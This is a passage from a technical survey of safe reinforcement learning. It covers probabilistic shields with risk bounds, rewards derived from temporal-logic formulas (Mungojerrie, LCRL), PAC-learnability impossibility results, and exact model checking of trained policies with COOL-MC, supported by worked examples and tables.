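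Bounding the accident probability is difficult because it is an average over all possible runs, while a shield observes only one of them. This doesn't matter when the bound is 0, because an action that can lead to an accident is then unacceptable whatever happens in other runs. The theorem also assumes that the shield has access only to the run so far and the currently proposed choice. A model checker could compute the accident probability from the complete policy, but the policy keeps changing during training.

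### Guessing what happens in the other runs

A shield therefore has to assume something about the runs it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues work out several ways of doing this.

Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible everywhere else. It starts with a budget equal to the bound minus the lowest achievable risk, then subtracts the risk each choice adds, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. Unlike the δ-shield, it therefore keeps track of risk already taken. In the three-stage example with a bound of 0.2, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A risky first action uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of it. A risky second action would use another 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it permits an unsafe one in the two-room model. The budget there is 0.5, and pressing the button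 in either room uses 0.5. Since no run visits both rooms, the shield permits both presses.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes that every other choice will be the riskiest one, so the controller must make cautious choices before it is allowed risky ones. In the three-stage example, the worst policy has a risk of 0.271, which is above the bound of 0.2. A cautious first action lowers this to 0.19, so the shield then allows a risky second action. It blocks a risky first action, even though a cautious second one would also have kept the total at 0.19. This shield guarantees the bound, but in the two-room model it never lets the controller press the button.

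The *saturated* shields lie between these. They keep the bound but would break it if they allowed any further policy. In the two-room model, one saturated shield permits pressing the button only on the left, and another only on the right. Others divide the allowance, for instance by letting the controller press with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields exist for every MDP and every bound that some policy can meet, but the proof doesn't show how to compute one, and someone also has to decide which safe policies to give up.

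Their practical method uses the controller's own behaviour to choose which actions to allow. The *offline* construction starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of past runs. For each recorded choice, it computes the highest accident probability that any policy could cause if the shield allowed that choice too. If this probability is within the bound, the shield allows the choice from then on. The order of the log matters, because allowing an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the permitted risk for a useful one later.

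The *online* construction does the same during operation and updates the shield after each episode. It therefore blocks a new choice the first time but may allow it from the next episode on. Updating after every step would break the guarantee. In the two-room model, a run that enters the left room would add the left button to an otherwise strict shield, and a run that enters the right room would add the right button. Every run would then end in an accident, even though each addition looks harmless by itself.

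### What these shields cost

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks with between 15 and about 87,000 states. The table shows one, in which a drone must make deliveries without crashing. The model has 1,859 states, the bound is 0.2, and the controller pursues reward without regard to safety. Without a shield, the drone crashes with probability 0.240.

| Shield | Guarantees the bound | Crash probability | Choices allowed | Decisions per second | Extra memory |
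|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Yes | 0.000 | 21% | 2,700 | 2 MB |
| δ-shield | No | 0.000 | 21% | 2,600 | 2 MB |
| δ-shield, additive | No | 0.240 | 100% | 2,600 | 2 MB |
| Optimistic | No | 0.242 | 100% | 1,800 | 4 MB |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0.000 | 21% | 2,300 | 2 MB |
| Offline | Yes | 0.200 | 66% | 1,600 | 229 MB |
| Online | Yes | 0.160 | 54% | 700 | 432 MB |
| Offline, current state only | Yes | 0.054 | 24% | 1,200 | 194 MB |

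The crash probabilities for the optimistic and online shields come from simulation, which is why one of them is slightly above the unshielded value. All four tasks have a policy without any risk, so opt starts at 0 and the ordinary δ-shield matches the classical one. The additive version limits the difference between two risks instead of their ratio, and it blocks nothing here.

The offline shield uses the full allowance and permits three times as many choices as the classical one, but it needs data and memory. The researchers built it from a million logged steps, although about 40,000 gave nearly the same result in most settings (the drone in the table was an exception). The last row shows a version that ignores the history and uses only the current state. It was usually stricter than the full offline shield, but it sometimes allowed more on a power-management task.

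In practice, the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one, and the optimistic shield could greatly exceed the risk bound. On a larger drone task with a controller that acted at random and a bound of 0.01, the crash probability reached 0.785 with the optimistic shield, compared with 0.010 with the offline shield.

All these calculations assume complete knowledge of the MDP. The largest task is also far smaller than the Pac-Man model, which has 10¹² states, and Heck and colleagues leave extending their method to models reduced to their safety-relevant part for future work. For now, a designer has to choose between a δ-shield that handles large mazes without guaranteeing a bound and a shield that guarantees one but only for much smaller models.

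### A risk budget that the learner manages

The impossibility theorem leaves another way out, which is to have the learner declare how much risk it intends to take in each possible future. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had published a method of this kind a year before the theorem. They attach a number q to every state, called the safety level, which is the highest accident probability still permitted from there on. At the start, q equals the overall bound. With each action, the learner also assigns a level to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

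1. The average of the next levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most q.
2. No next level is lower than the smallest accident probability achievable from that state. For an accident itself, the level is 1.

In the three-stage example with a bound of 0.2, a risky first action leaves a level of at most x ≈ 0.111 for the second stage, since 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · x = 0.2. A second risky action would need a level of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. In the two-room model, the learner must divide the allowance before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to each, but not 1 to both.

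Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove by induction on the number of steps that every policy that chooses actions based on the state and its level keeps the overall bound. Within zero steps, the accident probability is at most q, because accident states have level 1 and the probability is 0 for all other states. If the claim holds for n steps, then the accident probability within n + 1 steps is at most the weighted average of the next levels, which the first condition keeps at or below q. They also show that the best policy under this shield is the best of all safe policies, provided that the smallest accident probabilities are exact. In practice, the method uses upper bounds on these probabilities from a sound variant of value iteration, which preserves safety but may reduce the reward.

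They trained PPO with this shield on several small tasks and on Pac-Man in a 15 × 19 maze with one ghost. Without the coins, which serve as the dots, the maze has more than 100,000 states. The bound was 0.01 for games of up to 1,000 steps, and the shielded learner stayed within it throughout training and testing. That bound is far below the 16% of games lost under the δ-shield, though the mazes and ghosts differ.

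The shielded learner also earned clearly more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common algorithms that learn to respect a constraint without a model. Part of this advantage may come from the strict bounds, which both algorithms seem to handle poorly. In another test, with a bound of 0.5, CPO found roughly the best policy in two tasks, but more slowly. One drawback of the shield is that the added safety levels enlarge the learning problem. On two tasks that involved crossing a lake of lava, the shielded learner took much longer than plain PPO, which went straight across.

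The method requires known transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, and recent work tries to relax this requirement. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the learner explores and compute the shield from those estimates. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future risk instead of a model, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, also learn an estimate of future risk, but for whole sequences of actions. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that evaluates single steps, and the learner performed its task equally well.

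## Training a policy from a temporal-logic formula

A shield restricts the learner's actions, but the designer still has to write a reward that makes the robot do its job. Take a patrol robot that has to visit regions a and b again and again and must never enter region c:

G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c

"G F a" means that at every point of the run, another visit to a is still to come.

The alternative is to compute the reward from the formula. The learner then needs no model of the environment and learns by trying actions and observing the labels of the states it reaches. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) presents such a construction, a proof that it is correct and an implementation in a tool called Mungojerrie. The construction covers all ω-regular objectives, a class of properties of infinite runs that includes everything expressible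 in LTL.

### From the formula to a Büchi automaton

The automaton for the two-office robot was a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that passes through a marked state infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues mark transitions instead of states and call them accepting. The patrol formula needs three states:

| State | After a | After b | After c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a | Waiting for b | No change | Broken |
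| Waiting for b | No change | Waiting for a (accepting) | Broken |
| Broken | No change | No change | No change |

Each accepting transition completes one round of the patrol. A robot that completes infinitely many rounds visits both regions infinitely often. It also never enters c, because doing so would move the automaton permanently to "Broken".

This automaton is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the label determine the next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every formula, however. For F G a ("from some point on, a holds forever"), the automaton would have to detect the moment after which a never fails again, which depends on the future. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can handle this formula because it has two parts. It starts in a part without accepting transitions and can jump to a second part, which is deterministic. For F G a, the jump is a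 guess that a will hold from then on, and the run is rejected if a fails later. In the product with the MDP, the jump becomes an extra action, so the learner chooses when to take it. The patrol automaton is a special case that needs no jump.

Some Büchi automata with guesses are unsuitable because guessing correctly requires knowledge of future events, which no controller has. Hahn and colleagues use a translation that ensures the best policy in the product achieves the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula in the original MDP.

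The program does not have to build the full product, because it can update the automaton after each step and pass the learner the current combined state. With 25 positions and three automaton states, a learner that stores its values in a table needs at most 75 rows.

### A reward that pays only once

Hahn and colleagues add a state to the product, and the run ends when it reaches that state. Each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ, where the user chooses ζ between 0 and 1. Reaching the added state gives a reward of 1, and all other transitions give 0. A policy's expected reward is therefore its probability of reaching the added state.

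A run that would take k accepting transitions receives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A run that would take infinitely many receives it with probability 1, however far apart they are. The reward can mislead the learner only on runs that would take some accepting transitions and then no more. These runs should earn nothing, but they earn 1 with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k · (1 − ζ).

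Let P be the probability that a policy satisfies the formula, and R its expected reward. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. Hahn and colleagues prove that

P ≤ R ≤ P + (1 − ζ) · f.

As ζ approaches 1, R approaches P. The product has finitely many simple policies, so the best value of P exceeds the next best by a fixed gap. Once (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than this gap for every policy, no inferior policy can earn more reward than the best one, so maximising the reward maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

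Suppose the patrol robot chooses once between two routes. On the north route it strays into c right at the start with probability 0.2 and is safe forever after that, so P = 0.8. On the south route it strays into c with probability 0.01 in every round. Sooner or later this will happen, so P = 0. The expected reward of the south route follows from the equation R = 0.99 · ((1 − ζ) + ζ · R):

| ζ | Reward, south | Reward, north | Learner's choice |
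|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.8 | South |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.8 | North |
| 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.8 | North |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.8 | North |

The choice switches at about ζ = 0.96. Since f is 99 on the south route and the gap is 0.8, the general proof guarantees the right choice only above ζ = 0.992.

If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then in theory any ζ works, because only such a policy earns the reward with certainty. But a learner that works from samples may not detect the difference. Hahn and colleagues show this on a model with 41 states and two chains. The first chain is full of accepting transitions but ends where there are none. The second has none until its end, where they continue forever. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at various values of ζ. At low values, the learner rated both chains equally good and chose between them at random, and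 model checking gave the resulting policy a 0.5 probability of satisfying the formula. At higher values, the learner settled on the second chain, and this probability jumped to 1. Its estimate for the first chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

A high ζ, however, delays reward. At ζ = 0.999, a robot completes a thousand rounds on average before it receives any. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) identify this delay as the construction's drawback because it forces long training episodes. They propose a variant that gives rewards earlier and show that it amounts to a special form of discounting.

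### Why rewards from Rabin automata failed

According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and other researchers were the first to propose LTL objectives for model-free learning, in 2014. Their method derived rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton, a type that can express every ω-regular objective. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, one "bad" and one "good". It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. The 2014 method chose one pair, rewarded its good transitions and penalized its bad ones.

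Hahn and colleagues found two flaws. The simpler one is that average reward depends on how often good transitions occur, while the formula requires only that they never stop. For example, one policy is certain to take a good transition every ten steps, while another either takes one at every step or never takes any, each with probability 0.5. The average reward per step is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, so the learner chooses the second. When the reward ends the run, its expected value is 1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

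The other flaw appears when the automaton has several pairs. In their example, the robot starts in one corner of a square of four cells, and the opposite corner is forbidden. It may settle permanently in either of the remaining corners, g₀ and g₁. The action "go" moves the robot to one of the two neighbouring corners at random, and "rest" keeps it where it is. Going once and then resting is certain to satisfy the formula.

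But the automaton has one acceptance pair for settling in g₀ and another for settling in g₁, and the reward uses only one of them. A learner rewarded only for settling in g₀ will leave g₁ if it lands there. If "go" picks each neighbour with probability 0.5, the robot then returns to the start half the time and otherwise enters the forbidden corner. Its probability x of settling in g₀ from the start satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 · x, so x = 2/3. Rewarding g₁ instead gives the same probability. A Büchi automaton has a single acceptance condition, so there is no pair to choose in advance.

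### Mungojerrie: checking what the learner found

The 2018 evaluation covers 21 small models with 3 to 122 states, and the largest product has about 1,100 states. The models include windy grids, a slippery frozen lake, a traffic network and both counterexamples to the Rabin rewards. In every model, the model checker confirmed the maximum probability that the learner had computed. This probability was 1 for 19 models, 0.5 for one and 0.823 for the small frozen lake.

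*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that reads the environment as a PRISM model but hides its probabilities from the learner, which only observes sampled steps. When training ends, the tool builds the Markov chain induced by the learned policy and passes it to a probabilistic model checker. In one example, a gambler starts with 5 units, wants to reach 7 and quits if her wealth falls to 1 unit more than once. The learned policy avoids the state with 1 unit, and the checker can verify that the policy succeeds with probability 5/7.

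This final step matters because correct values do not always give a correct policy. Suppose that in some state one action completes a round and another does nothing. Both have value 1, because the robot can still complete infinitely many rounds after idling once. But a policy that always idles there never completes a round. Mungojerrie therefore chooses at random among all actions with the highest value, so the robot repeatedly takes the action that completes a round.

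Two automata for the same formula can also produce different policies, even when the same theorem underlies the reward. Hahn and colleagues tested (F G x) ∨ (G F y) on a model with 108 decision points, in which long stretches of x can lead the learner to commit too early to "x forever". After 2,000 episodes, training with one automaton reliably produced a policy that satisfied the formula with probability 1, while training with the other mostly produced policies that satisfied it with probability 0.5.

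Someone who has the full model could have the checker compute the best policy directly, without any learning. Mungojerrie is meant to test reward constructions on models where the right answer is available, so its results are weak evidence of how those constructions perform in environments too large or too poorly understood to model.

### LCRL: larger tasks, weaker checks

The tool LCRL (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022) also translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and runs it alongside the environment. If the automaton has several sets of accepting states, the learner receives a reward for reaching a set it has not yet visited in the current round. Once it has visited all of them, a new round starts.

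LCRL discounts the future by a factor η, but only at steps that bring a reward. Ordinary discounting would also penalise the time between rewards and favour a fast, unreliable policy over a slow, reliable one. If each reward is a constant r, a run with k rewards returns

r · (1 + η + … + ηᵏ⁻¹) = r · (1 − ηᵏ) / (1 − η).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expression 1 − ζᵏ from the construction that ends the run, with η in place of ζ. LCRL should therefore have the same problem with runs that succeed for a while and then fail. With one reward per round and the tool's default of η = 0.95, the south route, which is certain to fail eventually, would score 0.832, higher than the north route's 0.8.

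Hasanbeig and colleagues report 27 experiments, one of which uses exactly the patrol formula. The table shows five of the experiments. The estimates are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors.

| Task | States | LCRL's estimate | Optimum according to PRISM | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol a and b, avoid c | 25 | 0.994 ± 0.006 | 1 | 0.1 minutes |
| Frozen lake, four regions in order | 400 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.972 | 2.5 minutes |
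| Frozen lake, four regions in order | 1,600 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.947 | 9 minutes |
| Mars rover | Infinitely many | 0.991 ± 0.002 | Not available | 9 hours |
| Pac-Man, two food sources | 4,251,000 | 0.282 ± 0.049 | Timed out | 62 hours |

In Pac-Man, standard Q-learning found no policy that satisfied the formula, so the automaton helps. The estimate for the 400-state lake is poor and varies widely, which suggests that some training runs largely failed.

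The third column gives the learner's estimates of the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, a quantity PRISM computes from the model. The probability that the finished policy satisfies the formula can differ from both numbers. In Mungojerrie's two chains, for example, the learner's estimate for its policy was far above the 0.5 found by model checking.

LCRL tests the finished policy by simulation. In one frozen-lake environment, Hasanbeig and colleagues tried 25 combinations of discount factor and learning rate, trained ten policies for each and ran every policy 100 times. On average, 95.7% of runs satisfied the formula, compared with an optimum of 99.8%. Such results are good evidence for a task that ends. For the patrol formula, a simulation can only show that the robot completed many rounds without entering c, since no finite run can confirm that it will continue forever.

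The word "certified" in the paper's subtitle refers to convergence. LCRL reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of steps if there are finitely many states and actions and the usual assumptions about learning hold. Hasanbeig and colleagues state that with neural networks the guarantee holds only asymptotically, so it doesn't cover the network that exists when training stops. They list a link to PRISM and Storm as future work.

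### No number of samples is enough for every environment

On the two patrol routes, how close ζ must be to 1 depends on the risk per round, which the learner does not know. The threshold is 0.96 for a risk of 1%, but it would be 0.9996 for a risk of 0.01%. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the necessary ζ generally depends on the transition probabilities. In practice, people therefore set ζ to a large default value and hope that it suffices.

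The problem comes from learning from samples, so a better reward would not solve it. Suppose a robot must never fall (G ¬fall) and has two actions. If it stays where it is, it falls with an unknown probability p at each step. If it leaves, it either falls immediately, with probability 0.5, or is safe forever.

| p | Probability of never falling if it always stays | Probability if it leaves at once | Best choice |
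|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Stay |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.5 | Leave |

If p is above zero, a robot that stays forever eventually falls, so the best choice at p = 10⁻⁶ differs from the best choice at p = 0. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall at p = 10⁻⁶, the learner has to try staying about ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million times. At p = 10⁻⁹, it needs about 3 billion tries. A learner that has seen no fall after any fixed number of tries can't tell whether p is zero or small.

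Compromises don't help much. Staying for a million steps and then leaving gives only 0.5 when p = 0. Tossing a coin once to choose between "always stay" and "leave" falls 0.25 short of the best choice in each environment, and every other mixture falls further short in one of the two.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next two steps" is finitary, but "always safe", "eventually reach the goal" and the patrol formula are not. A PAC algorithm must return a policy within a chosen distance ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend only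 on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, and must grow polynomially in all of these except the formula.

The proof uses two environments with the same states and actions. In the first, one action leads from the start to the goal with probability p per try and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second environment the two actions swap roles. Otherwise the robot stays at the start. Until it has left the start at least once, the learner has no information about which environment it is in, and it can only guess. This gives the lower bound

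N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

on the number N of samples. For δ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶, N is at least 2.3 million. (This is less than 3 million because even a blind guess is right half the time.) As p approaches 0, the bound grows without limit.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other formula that isn't finitary, using the fact that no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies such a formula. In the patrol example, a robot can complete any number of rounds and still break the formula by entering c in the next step. They attach such a pattern to the two environments, so that satisfying the formula becomes the same problem as reaching the goal. The theorem even covers learners that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

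Their experiments match the theory. They ran several published algorithms, including that of Hahn and colleagues, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90% of attempts rose steeply.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties. They attribute this to a lack of robustness: an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can turn the best policy into the worst. Discounted rewards don't have this problem. If the robot earned 1 for every step without a fall, discounted by 0.99, staying would be worth 100 at p = 0 and 99.99 at p = 10⁻⁶, so the learner could ignore the difference. But it has to tell these two cases apart to satisfy an "always" formula. It also follows that no translation of a safety formula into discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy nearly optimal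 for the rewards is also nearly optimal for the formula, at least if each step of the translated task uses at most a fixed number of steps in the real one.

### Changing the question

The theorems leave several ways out, and each gives up part of the original aim.

The most direct option is to add a time limit to the formula. If the robot only has to avoid falling for 1,000 steps, staying succeeds with probability 0.999 at p = 10⁻⁶, and a learner that treats p as zero loses almost nothing. Yang and colleagues prove that PAC algorithms exist for all formulas with such a limit. These formulas are unwieldy in plain LTL, since "safe for 100 steps" needs a conjunction of 100 terms, but shorter notations exist. For machines with a limited service life, a bounded formula may also be closer to the real requirement than "forever".

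Another approach discounts the logic itself, so that events in the distant future count for less. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, object that discounted versions of LTL differ significantly in meaning from the original. Similarly, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* treats the rewards with a fixed ζ or η as proxies that agree with the formula only in a limit that no actual run of the algorithm reaches. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the proxies are PAC-learnable, but a guarantee about a proxy carries over to the formula only if ζ is large enough.

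Perez and colleagues keep the original meaning and add a parameter instead. Their ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them at least twice. From then on, the run's finite behaviour reflects its infinite behaviour. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all simple policies. In the falling-robot example, T is about 3 million for p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.05, but only a few steps for p = 0.

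Given T, their algorithm, called ω-PAC, proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps a model of the environment with estimated probabilities. Any action it has tried fewer than k times in a state counts as leading straight to success.
2. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model, using the planning methods of model checking.
3. It follows that policy for T steps from the start and updates the estimates.
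4. It stops once it has tried every action that the policy can use within T steps at least k times.

The optimism in step 1 leads the learner to unexplored places. Perez and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum, and that the number of samples is polynomial in the relevant quantities, now including T.

However, the user has to supply T, which depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know. The paper gives an upper bound on T for users who know the smallest positive transition probability, but this bound is enormous in the worst case. For the falling robot, with three states and a smallest probability of 10⁻⁶, it is about 2 · 10¹⁹ steps. The result is still useful because it identifies what an engineer needs to know to get a guarantee, which is a value for T that they can justify. The guarantee is lost if they guess too low.

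A weaker guarantee is convergence in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to achieve this with average rewards per step. The frequency problem of the Rabin rewards makes this difficult. Alur and colleagues had proved that no single reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards, works for G F b in every environment. They left open whether one could design a machine for each given set of states and actions without knowing the probabilities. The 2024 paper shows that this is possible if the reward can depend on a finite memory of the run, and proves that a reward without memory is not enough in general. It also gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy for any LTL formula. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because convergence guarantees nothing about the policy after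 3 million steps or any other fixed number. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) develops the average-reward approach further for tasks that never end.

### One network for many formulas

Mungojerrie and LCRL train a new policy for every formula. *DeepLTL* (2024) instead trains a single policy that takes the formula as an input and must satisfy formulas that were not used in training. The test tasks include sequences such as F (p₁ ∧ F (p₂ ∧ F p₃)), tasks that combine goals with places to avoid, and nested formulas with up to nine different labels. Some tasks require the policy to keep visiting places forever or to stay somewhere permanently. The paper compares DeepLTL with two earlier methods for general LTL tasks.

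For complex tasks that end, *DeepLTL* reports the success rate and the average number of steps. Both are measured on sampled runs, so neither proves anything about the trained network. A high success rate can support a statistical estimate for the tested formulas, but the impossibility theorem shows that samples alone cannot give a general guarantee for tasks that never end. A proof would require a model of the environment and an exact check of the trained network, or a certificate if the states are continuous. Each new formula would need its own check because the formula is part of the policy's input, and the network therefore induces a different Markov chain for each one.

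## Frozen lake and larger grids: checking a trained policy exactly

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for checking trained networks exactly. It connects Storm to OpenAI Gym, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments.

The user supplies an MDP in the PRISM language and a PCTL formula. A PRISM model consists of variables and commands. Each command has a condition, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. For the robot with two routes, with s = 0 for the start, 2 for the goal and 3 for the hole, the short route is a single line:

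[short] s=0 → 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3) + 0.1:(s'=0)

One PRISM command covers every state that meets its condition, so a short text can describe a model with millions of states. The learner can train in the PRISM model or in a separate Gym environment. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the two, and its result applies only to the PRISM model as written, including any errors in it.

After training, the tool builds the induced Markov chain step by step:

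1. It starts with the initial state.
2. It feeds the state to the network and reads off the chosen action.
3. It looks up where this action can lead in the PRISM model, and adds those transitions to the chain.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no new ones turn up. States in which the formula is already decided need no further exploration.
5. Storm computes the probability on the finished chain.

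### Frozen Lake by hand

Frozen Lake is a standard exercise on a 4 × 4 grid, with squares numbered 0 to 15 row by row. The agent starts on 0 and has to reach a frisbee on 15 without falling into the holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction or either of the two perpendicular directions, with probability 1/3 each. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it is.

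Gross and colleagues trained a network on this task for 100,000 episodes. They report that it chooses "down" on square 9 and "left" on square 6, the only square from which it can fall. Filling in the best actions everywhere else gives this chain:

| Square | Action | Possible next squares, each with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 0, 0, 4 |
| 4 | Left | 4, 0, 8 |
| 8 | Up | 4, 8, 9 |
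| 9 | Down | 13, 8, 10 |
| 10 | Left | 9, 6, 14 |
| 13 | Right | 14, 9, 13 |
| 14 | Down | 14, 13, 15 (frisbee) |
| 6 | Left | 5 (hole), 2, 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Up | The same square or its neighbours in the top row |

Adding states for the hole and the frisbee, and a final state for runs that have ended in the water, gives 14 states and 34 transitions, which matches the size Gross and colleagues report. The full MDP has 17 states and 152 transitions.

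Let p₉ be the probability of reaching the frisbee from square 9, and so on. From 0, 4, 8 and the top row, the agent always gets to 9 sooner or later, so these squares share the value p₉. The others follow from

3p₉ = p₁₃ + p₉ + p₁₀

3p₁₀ = p₉ + p₆ + p₁₄

3p₁₃ = p₁₄ + p₉ + p₁₃

3p₁₄ = p₁₄ + p₁₃ + 1

3p₆ = 0 + p₉ + p₁₀

The solution is p₉ = 14/17 = 0.824, so the agent falls into the water with probability 3/17, or 0.18, as Gross and colleagues found. If it slips from 9 to 10, its chance of reaching the frisbee drops to 13/17, or 0.76, which also matches their result.

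No policy reaches the frisbee more often than this one, even with its 18% risk. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the highest possible probability of reaching it as 0.822, using slightly rounded slip probabilities. The training scores would have suggested a much worse policy. Even in its best 100 consecutive episodes, the learner reached the frisbee only 56 times, for an average reward of 0.56, probably because it still chose at least 10% of its actions at random.

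### Reachable states set the limit

COOL-MC uses the network only to turn a state into an action, and evaluates it once per state. The number of layers and how they are connected therefore don't affect the method, whereas the solver-based checks used on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks have to encode the network itself. However, COOL-MC requires finitely many states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state.

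The 2022 experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | Never runs out of fuel |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 seconds | Never goes bankrupt |
| James Bond, a simplified Atari game | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 minutes | Game ends within 15 steps with probability 0.23 |
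| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 471 steps to a collision on average |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 minutes | 546 steps on average |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | Check failed |

The taxi's policy visits only 3% of the states, but on the collision grids, fixing the policy hardly reduces the number of states. An agent there has to avoid two moving obstacles, and the chain contains all 100³, or one million, combinations of the three positions on 100 squares.

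The saving on these grids comes from having fewer transitions. The agent has four possible actions in each state and the policy picks one, so the 10 × 10 model shrinks from 118.6 million transitions to 29.3 million. Storm ran out of memory on the original MDP but could check the smaller chain. On the 12 × 12 grid, the tool built a chain with 89.2 million transitions, but Storm could not check it.

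The collision results are a better test of the tool than of the network, because the network was not trained under the conditions in which it was checked. Gross and colleagues list much smaller grids without slipping as the training setting, but the check used larger grids where the agent sometimes fails to move.

### Coarser sensors

The same construction can show what would happen if the controller received less precise information than it did in training. Suppose a taxi's fuel level runs from 0 to 10, but a cheaper gauge gives the same reading for all the upper levels. COOL-MC offers two ways to model this.

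Remapping replaces a group of readings with one representative value. For instance, the network receives a 6 whenever the true level is between 6 and 10. The network still chooses one action per state, and Storm returns a single probability.

Lumping leaves open which reading the network receives. If levels 8, 9 and 10 form a group, then at each of these levels the model permits every action that the network would choose at any of the three. Write a state as (q, i), where i is the fuel level and q is everything else, and let K be the group that contains i. The permitted actions are then

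τ(q, i) = the set of all π(q, k) with k in K,

where π is the original policy. Several actions may remain in a state, so the result is an MDP again, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of choosing among them.

For example, suppose the robot's network takes the long route with a full battery and the short one with a half-full battery, and the battery has no other effect. If the sensor can't distinguish the two levels, both routes are permitted in s. The model is then the original MDP, and the probability of success lies between 0.889 and 0.972. These bounds hold for any pattern of readings within the group, including patterns that no real gauge would produce, so they can be wider than necessary. In the taxi experiments, the bounds narrowed when the group contained fewer fuel levels.

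*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to bound the damage an attacker can do if they can shift a sensor reading by up to a fixed amount.

### Policies that choose at random

The basic method has changed little since 2022, but researchers have applied it to new kinds of policies. Most of this work is in preprints by Dennis Gross, the tool's first author, alone or with colleagues. It shows what the tool can do when its developers use it, which is weaker evidence than a test by an independent group.

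Algorithms such as PPO learn a probability for each action. The 2022 version checked only the most likely action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the check to every action with a positive probability and weights each action's transitions by that probability.

| Property | Likeliest action only | All actions |
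|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road safely | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) |
| Crazy Climber: a falling object eventually hits the player | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |

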